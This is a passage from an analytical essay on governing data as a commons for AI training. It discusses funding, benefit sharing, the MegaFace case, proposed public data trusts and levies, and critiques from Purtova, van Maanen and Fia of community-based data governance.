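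Each funding model has a weakness. The US government committed $1.5 billion to All of Us over ten years from 2016, or $1,500 for each of the million people whose data it hopes to collect. Few other funders could commit that much, but the ten years are now ending and the programme depends on Congress continuing to fund it. Common Voice meets its funders every quarter, and a foundation can change its priorities much faster than a government can repeal a law. Members are probably more loyal, but they have less money. OpenStreetMap waives the membership fee for active mappers, which is fair but raises no money.

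The Lab points out that data is costly to produce but cheap to reproduce, and suggests charging for services such as support and analysis instead of access. The Wikimedia Foundation already does something similar. It lets anyone reuse Wikipedia's text for free but charges heavy users for a faster and more reliable feed, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. Those companies pay because Wikipedia changes every minute, whereas the library's speech corpus changes so slowly that a company could download it once and never need a paid service.

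### The New Commons Challenge

Prizes are another source of money. In April 2025, the GovLab's *The New Commons Challenge* announced two $100,000 grants for data commons that would help with disaster response or local decisions. The Open Data Policy Lab, a collaboration between the GovLab and Microsoft, ran the competition, so one of the companies best placed to profit from shared data also helps promote data sharing.

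Demand was high. The GovLab's *Signals of Demand* counts around 75 submissions that dealt only with local decision-making and 69 on humanitarian response.

Open Data Policy Lab's *Building the Future of Public Interest AI* (2025) describes the winners. Brazil's CERTI Amazônia Institute won the award for improving an existing commons, with an index that turns environmental data into tools for tracking deforestation. The index covers the Legal Amazon, which spans nine states and about 61% of Brazil. A peace research programme at New York University won the award for a new commons, the Malawi Voice Data Commons. Rural Malawians will be able to report floods or violence in their own languages, and the reports will become multilingual data for humanitarian work. Four other projects received honorary distinctions but no prize money, including one that is building a commons for more than 5,000 informal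 settlements in 18 African countries.

€100,000 would cover the library's budget for about four and a half years if volunteers kept working unpaid. The winners have bigger plans, so their grants will probably run out sooner. The Lab also promised them mentoring and technical help, which may make it easier to find longer-term funding. The number of proposals shows that many people want to start a data commons, but it is weak evidence of how many developers want to use one.

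### Why the largest companies may gain most

If the library's free corpus of recordings makes a voice assistant worth €1 more per user each year, a start-up with 10,000 users gains €10,000 a year, while a company with 10 million users gains €10 million. The company may already have good speech data, so perhaps the corpus is worth only 10 cents per user to it. It would still gain €1 million a year, a hundred times as much as the start-up.

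Access is equal here, but data is useful only with computers to train on, engineers to build the product and customers to buy it, and the large company has more of all three. An open licence usually requires only credit, and share-alike terms rarely apply to a model that stays on a company's own servers, so the company owes the library neither money nor work. Copying the recordings doesn't use them up, so other users have little reason to object. Meanwhile, the library and its volunteers continue to provide the money and work needed for corrections and new speech.

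Garrido-Merchán argues that the best-resourced users benefit most from open benchmarks, software and models but contribute least to maintaining them. He adds that the communities that maintain these resources have few ways to penalize such users short of excluding them. He also warns of "openwashing", in which a developer releases a model openly but keeps its training data secret and trains it on computers that few others could afford. The developer gets credit for openness even though nobody else could build or properly check the model. He does not measure how common either problem is.

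### Photographs and face recognition

People can have little control over material they have shared openly. In 2014, for example, the photo site Flickr held almost 400 million pictures under Creative Commons licences. Tarkowski and Warso (2023), in *AI_Commons*, describe how researchers put about a quarter of them into a dataset called YFCC100M. The researchers came from Yahoo Labs, Snapchat, a US national laboratory and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. A group of research institutions and companies later took 3 million of the pictures to make MegaFace, a dataset for training and testing face recognition. Hundreds of projects, some for surveillance or the military, used models trained on datasets like these.

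MegaFace became controversial in 2019, when Adam Harvey's research drew attention to it. The photographers had chosen licences that allowed reuse, but the people in the pictures had not agreed to it, and they could not rely on copyright because it normally belongs to the photographer. Harvey also found that makers of face datasets had failed to credit photographers or ignored limits on commercial use. Some experts told Tarkowski and Warso that even these breaches might not matter, because fair use or the European exceptions for text and data mining could cover the copying.

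Tarkowski and Warso surveyed people who share photographs openly and found them unsure who should take responsibility. At a workshop in San Francisco, somebody asked who had dropped the ball, and the answer was "Everyone did." Tarkowski and Warso call this a governance vacuum. They contrast an open-access commons, which has hardly any rules beyond its licences, with a stronger commons that also enforces norms on responsible use. The people they consulted broadly agreed that AI training data needs the stronger kind.

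The case is better evidence of harm than of profit, since Tarkowski and Warso do not estimate what anyone earned from the pictures, and universities used them as well as companies. But it supports the capture objection in one respect, because neither the photographers nor their subjects had a practical way to negotiate once the photographs were circulating. It also shows the limits of sharing revenue, since a person whose face was used to train a surveillance system would probably rather be left out than paid.

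### Who uses open corpora

If the capture objection is right, large companies use open data heavily and contribute little to it. The evidence is incomplete, because people can download an open corpus without explaining why. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on text from Common Crawl, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and models from non-profit groups. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that a single family's foundation had paid for nearly all of Common Crawl's work for 15 years. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000. They didn't have to give anything, but the donations were very small compared with what they spend on training.

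Heavy users can also raise a commons' costs. In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that its bandwidth for downloading images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs that collect material for AI. Automated programs accounted for about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they often request obscure pages that its nearby servers have not saved.

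Smaller developers, including the team behind Apertus, rely on the same sources. These examples show that developers of every size use open data and that at least some of the richest have paid little for it, but they don't show how the gains are divided.

### What small developers would lose

A start-up that gains €10,000 a year from a free corpus has little reason to give it up just because a large rival gains €1 million. Without the corpus, it would have to collect and check its own 300 hours of speech. On the assumptions above, that would cost €30,000, or three years of gains, and the start-up might never launch. The rival could easily afford the €30,000, so closing the corpus would mainly hurt the start-up.

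This reply is strong when the large company could easily get similar data elsewhere, but weaker for a language with so few speakers that the company had never collected any. The free corpus might then bring the company into a market that the start-up had to itself. Suppose the start-up earned €5 a year from each of its 10,000 users. With the corpus it earns €6 per user, but half its users leave for the large company's new assistant, so its income falls from €50,000 to €30,000. Speakers of the language may still be better off, even though the start-up is worse off, because they can now choose between two improved products.

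Tarkowski thinks public and open-source developers should be the main users of shared datasets. Otherwise, he argues, the only way a commons can keep large companies from gaining the most is to restrict access so heavily that the public benefits less. The proposals that follow are meant to avoid such restrictions by having users give something in return for access.

### A public data trust

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes that governments create a national data trust, which would charge commercial developers a percentage of their revenue for cleaned and documented data. The trust would collect text and images from the web, user data from large platforms, and the ratings that paid workers give to AI systems' answers. The developers' payments would support people who sustain the digital commons, for example through grants to artists. Canada already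 does something similar with a levy on cassettes and CDs.

The trust would have little bargaining power if developers could take some data from it and scrape the rest, so Chan and colleagues propose three checks on developers who agree to use only its data:

- The trust hides secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data. A model that has trained on the data should give the secret answer when the trust enters the matching input.
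- The developer hands over copies of the model from different stages of training. The trust repeats some stages to see whether its own data really leads from one copy to the next.
- The company that rents out the computers confirms that the model on sale is the one the trust examined.

A developer could pass the first check by mixing the trust's data with its own. Repeating parts of the training is expensive, and Chan and colleagues know of no way of choosing the parts that is certain to catch cheating. The last check fails if the developer runs the model on its own machines. In that case, the trust could compare the model's answers with those of the copy it examined, but only if the developer had handed over the finished version. The checks are therefore weakest for the largest and most important developers, because they own huge data centres.

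It is also unclear why a developer would sign up. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible, so they suggest either a law requiring the trust's permission to train commercial models on scraped data or a voluntary label similar to Fair Trade. Without a legal requirement, an American developer that expects to win a fair use case can scrape the web for free. Chan and colleagues also warn that the trust loses bargaining power as developers learn to train models on text generated by other models.

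The trust could itself be captured by companies that lobby its trustees or by a government that wants data for its intelligence services. Chan and colleagues propose giving it independence like a central bank's and letting it keep part of the revenue so that it wouldn't depend on the state. All this would take a lot of political will.

A revenue share is much more practical for data that nobody can scrape. INSIGHT, for example, can set a price before a researcher sees any eye scans.

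### Giving data back

Huang and Siddarth suggest that AI companies give data back to the commons. Companies would be expected or legally required to publish high-quality datasets, such as those they use to improve their models. They might also give a public body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, records of how people use their products, in a form that protects privacy. Huang and Siddarth expect this to help competitors and to let researchers study how AI affects jobs.

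A company that gives away data may lose its lead over rivals, so if giving is voluntary, it will tend to give the data its rivals need least. A law requiring contributions would have to define what counts as an acceptable one. If the voice assistant company had to return 30 hours of speech for the 300 it used, it could send 30 hours of customers saying "yes" and "no". Corrected transcripts of the words its software most often gets wrong would be far more useful, but only the company knows which words those are. Huang and Siddarth therefore call for outside scrutiny of what companies contribute. The library would also have to clean the new recordings and make sure the customers had agreed to share them.

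Another of their proposals is to give people who supply specialised data a stake in the resulting model, or a say in running it. A group of illustrators who trained an image model on their own work could do this because they would know who had contributed, whereas nobody could list the contributors to a corpus of web pages.

### Public computing with conditions

Computing time is easy to withhold, so a public computing centre can enforce conditions that the publisher of an open dataset can't. Tarkowski wants public centres to tie access to public goals and ensure that value returns to the commons. A centre might require developers to publish their models, or to give back the cleaned version of any shared dataset they use. It could cut off a developer that broke the terms without proving which data a finished model was trained on.

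However, these conditions affect only developers who need public computers. They help smaller developers compete, but the largest companies have their own computers and could keep using open data without paying. If the terms were too strict, small developers might rent computers from those companies instead. Tarkowski also acknowledges that public centres depend on Nvidia's chips and usually on private partners. Garrido-Merchán adds that officials, not users, decide who gets computing time, so a centre can relieve a shortage without giving the public much control.

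### One dollar each

Suppose one of these schemes succeeds, and AI companies with revenue of $10 billion hand over 1% of it. If every contributor gets an equal share, the payment to each is

payment = r × R / N

where r is the share of revenue, R is the revenue and N is the number of contributors. The total is $100 million. If 100 million people wrote or photographed something in the training data, each gets one dollar, and even a 10% share would give them only ten dollars. If it cost 50 cents to find and pay each person, administration would use up half of the one-dollar payment.

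The same $100 million could fund 1,000 grants the size of the New Commons Challenge's or, if a euro is worth about a dollar, roughly 400 projects like the library's for ten years. So for data from the open web, shared services look like much better value than individual payments.

Unequal payments would not solve the problem. Huang and Siddarth point out that paying people according to how much data they supply could encourage them to spend more time online. Much web data is also hard to trace to an owner, and large rights holders might rewrite their standard contracts so that the payments go to them instead of the creators.

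Individual payment makes more sense in small groups. If the voice assistant earns €5 million a year and the company gives 1% (€50,000) to the library's 600 volunteers, each receives about €83. The volunteers could reasonably take the money, or vote to use it to pay for two and a half years of administering the rules.

An average can also hide serious losses. An illustrator who loses half of her commissions to an image generator gains almost nothing from one dollar or better dataset storage. The artists' fund that Chan and colleagues propose would help her more, but somebody would have to choose who gets the grants.

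Creative Commons favours shared funding. Its *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for a European Commission consultation in October, proposes a general fund for open information, financed by a levy. Individual creators would have no legal right to payment. A levy needn't depend on which data trained which model, so it could avoid the data trust's verification problem. But Huang and Siddarth ask, about similar taxes, whether the company that trains a model or the one that sells a product based on it should pay, and how one country's tax could deal with a problem that crosses borders. *Key Issues* sets no rate for the levy and doesn't specify who would run the fund.

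Supporters of open licences disagree about benefit sharing too. In October 2023, Creative Commons and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that Huang and Siddarth founded, asked people at a Creative Commons summit how the organisation should respond to AI training. The project's *AI and the Commons* describes three camps. One wanted Creative Commons to keep to its core mission and promote non-commercial AI, another wanted it to act as a watchdog, and the third wanted a way to share the benefits when openly licensed works help to build proprietary models. In the principles it drew from the exercise, Creative Commons calls for developers' gains to reach all contributors, and for public investment in computing power and training data run as a commons.

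### Demands in late 2026

In *Gobernanza de datos en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, an article for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) objected that developers collect web data without compensating the communities that look after it. Paying communities avoids some of the problems with paying individuals. For example, an association that maintains a language archive has a bank account and costs that a payment could cover. But much web data comes from people who belong to no such community.

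The declaration Web Data for European Public AI calls for Europe to treat the crawling, storage and indexing of the public web as public infrastructure, paid for by governments, according to *Europe’s AI runs on web data it does not control* (Masanès, 2026). Six organisations agreed on it in Berlin on 6 October 2026, and 18 more had signed by 8 December. Europe is spending tens of billions of euros of public money on computing power and models, but both depend on web data controlled by organisations elsewhere, which could change their terms at any time. European crawling projects exist, but none has enough money to work on a large scale for long.

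The signatories include Apertus, LAION, PleIAs and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. Their support suggests that smaller developers see a need for shared web data, though they would be among the first to benefit from public funding. Their demand comes as the EU considers its 2028 to 2034 budget. The EU's special envoy for industrial AI has proposed a European model that would cost about €23 billion. One per cent of that, €230 million, would be a large budget for a web archive.

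The signatories want this infrastructure to be open to anyone who builds on it, as European satellite navigation is. That would presumably include the largest American companies, which could then train on data that European taxpayers had paid to collect. Europeans already accept a similar bargain with satellite navigation, which foreign phone makers profit from but people in Europe also use. Web data would be as good a bargain only if Europe had enough developers with the computers and customers to use it. Charging the heaviest users for a faster service, as Wikimedia does, could recover part of the cost without closing the data to anyone else.

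## Is a commons the right model for data?

Some critics doubt that data should be run as a commons at all. Their objections are weakest when a group can name its members and say what it wants the data for, and much stronger when the commons would cover the web text used to train large language models, because the people who wrote it have no way to meet, vote or leave. Addressing some of the harms that worry supporters of data commons also requires laws, whoever manages the data.

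### More data and nothing else

Economists sort goods by rivalry and excludability to work out how people can get enough of each. Farmers grow apples because they can sell them, so a market usually supplies enough. Nobody can easily charge passers-by for street lighting, so the state pays for it. Purtova and van Maanen base their main objection on this focus on supply, because a theory about supplying a good can only recommend ways to supply it.

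Purtova and van Maanen then apply the theory to data. Companies that profit from data can keep others from using it, so they already have good reason to collect it, but too little of it is shared. A hospital creates patient records anyway, but it has to pay for computers, legal advice and staff before outsiders can use the records, and it may gain nothing in return. Google has a different reason not to share its search data, which would help competing search engines. Under the theory, regulators should remove these costs and disincentives so that more data becomes available. They conclude that governing data as an economic good is "hardwired to only result in more data production". The theory doesn't show how to achieve privacy, democracy or even a healthy digital economy.

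They compare this to looking at a fish on a market stall. An economist can correctly call it a private good without knowing whether the species is endangered or how the catch affected the local fishing village.

The four organisations that pooled their passenger records in an earlier example could run into this problem. Suppose the records show that 80 hospital workers finish their shift after the last bus. The companies cut the late bus because it lost money, and better records won't make it profitable. The city has to pay for the bus or require the companies to run it. If officials spend two years negotiating the data pool instead, the pool has distracted them from restoring the late bus. But without any records, they might not have known how many workers were stranded.

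Purtova and van Maanen criticise only the use of economic models of data to reach goals other than supplying data. In the abstract of *Data as an economic good, data as a commons, and data governance* (2024), the published version of their paper, they call data governance "often a red herring". But in the conclusion of their preprint, they say the paper doesn't support the broad claim that data governance is a distraction. They also leave out theories that treat data as labour, capital or infrastructure.

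The argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often data projects crowd out better policies. It also has little force against people who want data for a definite purpose. The 20 hospitals that pooled their scans, for example, needed more data to estimate more precisely how many tumours a tool catches. The argument is stronger against the OECD's hope that more data exchange will create economic value more or less regardless of what anyone does with the data.

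Purtova and van Maanen suggest starting instead with the thing worth preserving. Organisers should say what it is, admit that this is a political choice, and let the people affected dispute the choice. They should do this before working out what it depends on and writing rules. If the library with the speech corpus did this, it would probably say that it wants people to keep speaking the regional language. That depends on parents, schools, broadcasters and employers at least as much as on recordings. The library might decide that €20,000 a year would do more good spent on evening classes than on staff to handle applications.

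This approach leaves room for a commons. Purtova and van Maanen think data can be a club good and also part of a larger shared resource, such as scientific knowledge. They discuss a proposal by Janis Wong and colleagues for a commons whose purpose is data protection. Its members would talk to experts and to one another before deciding which uses of their data to accept, instead of each clicking "agree" alone. Such a commons could succeed even if its members shared less data than before.

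### Scarce upkeep

The best reply from commons theory is that copies of data are plentiful, but the labour needed to maintain the data is scarce. Hess and Ostrom divided scholarly information into ideas, artefacts that express ideas (such as books and digital files), and facilities that store artefacts and make them available (such as libraries). Any number of people can use an idea, but books wear out and libraries deteriorate unless somebody maintains them.

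Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about AI training data. In his view, a resource can be a commons without being physically rival if careless use or too little upkeep can damage it. For example, if nobody keeps track of consent, the permissions behind a dataset become unreliable.

More users can make a dataset worse for everyone, even though using the data doesn't deplete it. Suppose a half-time curator at the library works 900 hours a year. The library's 200 applications take 600 of those hours, which leaves 300 for correcting transcripts, enough for 1,200 corrections at 15 minutes each. If applications rise to 300, they take all 900 hours and leave no time for corrections. This crowding problem is much like the one on Hardin's pasture, and the library needs rules about who gets the curator's time and what users contribute in return.

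This is a good answer to anyone who thinks commons theory doesn't apply to data because copying is free. It is a much weaker answer to Purtova and van Maanen. Upkeep produces better data, but they already accept that the economic models can deliver data of sufficient quantity and quality. They object to people expecting those models to deliver other things as well.

A shortage of labour also doesn't show that a community should be in charge, since a company or government agency can pay curators too. The US National Cancer Institute does so for the Genomic Data Commons. A community has the advantage when its members know things that hired staff don't. For example, speakers of a dialect can spot errors in a transcript that a curator from the capital would miss.

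Garrido-Merchán adds that the supply of good, openly licensed data is shrinking, which would make upkeep more urgent. He cites Purtova and van Maanen for this, but their preprint doesn't document such a decline. The studies of websites that block AI crawlers are better evidence, although they cover only the web.

Hess and Ostrom's work also supports part of the objection. When scientific journals moved online, publishers gained control over which articles libraries could offer, and smaller libraries lost access. Scientists responded by archiving their own papers and setting up open-access publishing. Hess and Ostrom could see the problem because they asked what scientific knowledge depends on, and they might have missed it if they had asked only how to produce more articles.

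### Thin and thick communities

A commons needs a community, and Fia and van Maanen complain that people who propose data commons rarely say which community they mean. It might be the people who supplied the data, the people it describes, the organisations that use it or everyone in a city. These groups want different things, so a promise to "involve the community" leaves it unclear who will decide.

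Fia and van Maanen place communities on a scale from thin ones, which share only a practical problem, to thick ones, which also share a way of life. The scale has seven dimensions and comes from Taylor Dotson, who studies technology and community. The table summarises both ends of the scale and compares them with the people whose writing ends up in a web-scale corpus.

| Dimension | Thin community | Thick community | Writers in a web-scale corpus |
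|---|---|---|---|
| Social ties | Loose and often temporary | Close and overlapping | Mostly none |
| Exchange and support | Contracts, with something expected in return | Mutual help, without keeping count | No agreement with one another |
| Talk | Occasional, mainly to pass on information | Frequent, often face to face | Only within small groups |
| Sense of belonging | Weak | Part of who a member is | Many don't know they are included |
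| Economic life | Deals between separate parties | Sharing and collective ownership | No joint activity |
| Politics and justice | Representatives and neutral procedures | Direct participation; disputes settled so that relationships survive | Nobody represents them all |
| Moral order | Individual choice comes first | Shared ideas of how to live | Many conflicting ideas |

Most groups fall between the two ends. Fia and van Maanen suggest asking what a member would lose by leaving. A business that leaves a pool of car data loses a supplier. A Māori family can't leave its people in the same way, and data about the Māori will keep affecting the family whatever it decides.

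The rules should reflect this difference. A thin community can mostly rely on contracts, fees and a right to leave, since a member who dislikes a decision has other options. A thick community needs stronger protection for members who disagree, because they would lose so much by leaving. Fia and van Maanen warn that a policy built on a community's supposed shared values can harm its vulnerable minorities. The two types also tend to share benefits differently. Thin communities usually accept that somebody owns the data and then negotiate over access and profits, while thick ones want a say in whether anyone collects the data at all.

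Neither set of rules works for a web-scale corpus. Such a corpus has no list of members, so nobody can say who may vote. Its writers can't easily leave, because they may not know they are in it and their text can't simply be removed from a trained model. If 100 million people wrote the text and 1% of them answered a survey, the organisers would have a million replies, probably from the people with the strongest opinions. A panel of 200 people chosen by lot would be more representative and could give sensible advice, but each member would stand for half a million strangers, and the panel would disband afterwards. Purtova describes a similar difficulty with groups that algorithms create, such as people whom a bank's software classifies as risky. Those people share an interest, but the group changes constantly and its members can't find one another.

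Smaller communities within the corpus could still govern their own parts. Wikipedia's editors already have rules and ways to settle disputes, and a language archive can hold elections. Such communities could negotiate with developers separately or form a federation. Everyone else would depend on general laws, or on an institution that acts for them but doesn't answer to them as members. Calling that institution a commons would stretch the meaning of the word, even if it did its job well.

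Fia and van Maanen use "community-washing" to describe policies that credit a project with trust or solidarity that its participants don't have. Their example is Sidewalk Toronto, a waterfront district that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs planned to fill with sensors. They argue that its proposed data scheme failed because it assumed that the city's communities had the same interests and needs. Sidewalk Labs blamed economic uncertainty when it abandoned the whole project in 2020, so the case is weaker evidence than they suggest. Still, Toronto's commuters, shopkeepers and residents were unlikely to agree on everything the sensors might record.

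Supporters of data commons can reply that a community doesn't have to exist before the commons does. Ostrom made this point in the early 1990s in an exchange with the political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, who argued that groups succeed largely because their members share beliefs, deal with one another directly, and expect to keep doing so. Ostrom agreed that this helps, but she thought the resource, the economy and outside politics matter too. She added that a government policy can bring people together to solve a problem, and that a sense of community may develop as they work on it. For instance, the volunteers behind the speech corpus may have been strangers when they began recording. Web writers are unlikely to develop such ties because they have no joint work to do.

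### Ostrom's warning about blueprints

Singleton and Taylor also raised a question about Ostrom's design principles. Long-lasting commons usually have good monitoring, but this may be because their members already trust one another enough to organise it. If so, strangers who copied the monitoring would still lack the trust that made those commons succeed. Comparing surviving commons with failed ones doesn't fully settle whether monitoring made the difference, since the survivors may also have had stronger communities to begin with.

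According to Fia and van Maanen, many writers on data have ignored Ostrom's warning against treating her findings as a blueprint. They cite the framework by Ruhaak and colleagues as one example. They also see a paradox in experts designing self-government for other people. A model from one country may not fit another, and a fixed model can't adapt as a community changes.

The warning applies most to frameworks that prescribe one arrangement for everybody. One test of a framework is whether two groups with different needs could follow it and end up with different rules. The framework from Ruhaak and colleagues largely passes, because a hospital and a language archive would give very different answers to its questions. The GovLab's guide also largely passes, even though the GovLab calls it a blueprint, because participants negotiate their own terms. The public data commons proposed by Zygmuntowski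 and colleagues does worse, because a public body would set the rules.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Version 1.0 framework, because it imposes hardly any rules about self-government, which is itself something of a shortcoming. Its version number also suggests that Goldstein, Gasser and Budish expected to revise it.

Another of Fia and van Maanen's complaints applies better to the Berkman Klein framework. They think many proposals focus on governing data and lose sight of what people want to do with it. Organisers could work through all six of the framework's layers without asking the people whose data would be pooled whether they want the pool at all. Asking them at the start would fix much of this problem.

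Frameworks also save time, which is the best argument for them. The villagers of Törbel had generations to work out how many cows each family could graze. A library that receives a company's request for data may have only a few weeks to respond, and a list of questions will help it remember issues such as appeals and data protection. The list causes problems when a funder or ministry treats it as a test that every project must pass in the same way.

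### Interviews with open data practitioners

*Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem*, a study published in May 2026, shows how much local needs differ. Méndez de Andés and Sonmez interviewed people in 12 countries across four continents for the Open Knowledge Foundation, with IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that campaigns for digital justice. They report 28 interviews in the summary but 26 interviewees in the methods section. The annex names 28 people: 12 in local government data, nine in open science and seven in open graphic design.

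Many of the problems they describe have little to do with a lack of openness. Towns publish figures they compiled for the national government, which are of little use to anyone else. Residents struggle to interpret raw files. Foreign funders start data projects in poorer countries and then stop paying. Universities help small towns analyse their data but often keep the data and methods to themselves. Scientists get little career credit for the slow work of preparing data for others, and those in poorer countries complain that large institutions use their data without properly crediting them.

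The interviewees also want different amounts of sharing. A project for physics students in Latin America adapted datasets and software to work with limited equipment, so that more people could use them. In India, a project called Science of the Seas hides or blurs the location of fishing grounds when fishing communities ask. Some graphic designers have taken their work off Instagram to keep Meta from mining it, but others need to stay visible to clients. A rule to share as much as possible would suit the students but could deprive the fishers of their livelihood.

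These findings support Purtova and van Maanen's view that more data is often not what people need. Méndez de Andés and Sonmez draw a different conclusion. They want to shift the focus from datasets to the communities that use them, which they consider the central idea of a data commons. They propose 12 collective rights, including a right to "low-tech" tools and a right to decide who sees how much detail. Several would be hard to enforce unless it were clear who owes what to whom. For example, the right to spaces for experimentation leaves unclear whether a town has to pay for one.

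The study is better at identifying problems than at showing that a commons solves them. Méndez de Andés and Sonmez chose projects partly from their own experience and limited local government cases to places with fewer than a million inhabitants. They don't report how many interviewees raised each problem. None of the listed interviewees works for a large AI company, and the study doesn't compare towns that run a data commons with similar towns that don't. The Open Knowledge Foundation had already changed its focus from open data infrastructure to data commons, so it had a stake in the findings.

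### When a law would work better

Some of the problems interviewees described require government action. Volunteers can't change how universities across a country promote scientists, or guarantee a town's budget for the next ten years. Méndez de Andés and Sonmez acknowledge that grassroots open science projects need government policies for sharing to last.

Purtova and van Maanen go further and argue that a commons can end up carrying the state's duties. They object that writers on the commons rarely say when a group's own rules are better than regulation. One of Ostrom's first studies was about how a community managed a local water basin, but they point out that environmental law does that job in Europe. They don't want citizens' groups to become "bandaids" for failures of regulation, especially in matters of fundamental rights or broken markets. Van Maanen and colleagues end their account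 of data commons by asking when public regulation would be more appropriate, but they don't answer the question.

The speech corpus's council can punish a company that breaks its contract, but it can do nothing about a fraudster who clones a voice from a recorded phone call. It also has no duty to protect people who never joined. A law against cloning voices without consent would apply to anyone who cloned a voice and would protect people whether or not they had joined.

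Self-government also takes time. Suppose a woman's data is in ten pools, run by her hospital, bank, bus company and so on, and each expects two hours a month from its members. She would spend 240 hours a year on meetings and reading, or six 40-hour weeks. She would probably ignore most of the pools, and their decisions would fall to people with more free time or a financial interest. Fia and van Maanen warn that many proposals assume people are able to take part, when the most disadvantaged often are not.

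Competition is another problem that users can't easily solve among themselves. If Google won't share its search data with rivals, a few thousand volunteers could pool their own searches, but their dataset would be tiny by comparison. Only a regulator could make Google share. The internet's scale makes regulation harder, because no single state governs all of it. Purtova and van Maanen note that states manage other global commons, such as the oceans and outer space, through treaties, which often use vague language and are poorly enforced. Thousands of small communities would have even more trouble coordinating.

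A commons and a regulator can do different jobs. The law can set limits that apply to everyone, such as a ban on cloning a voice without consent. Within those limits, volunteers who contribute recordings to a commons can decide whether to let a company use them at all, which a ministry has no good reason to decide for them. The law can also help a commons by recognising its right to make rules and enforcing its contracts. Communities also need rules between them, because one group's decision to share can expose another.

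The case for regulation also depends on a state that people can trust to regulate. Purtova and van Maanen write mainly about Europe, where they describe regulation as well developed. Elsewhere, the choice may be between a commons and no governance at all. Some Indigenous peoples want control of their data partly because governments have used statistics to manage them. A law would still help them if it recognised their authority over the data rather than giving that authority to a ministry.
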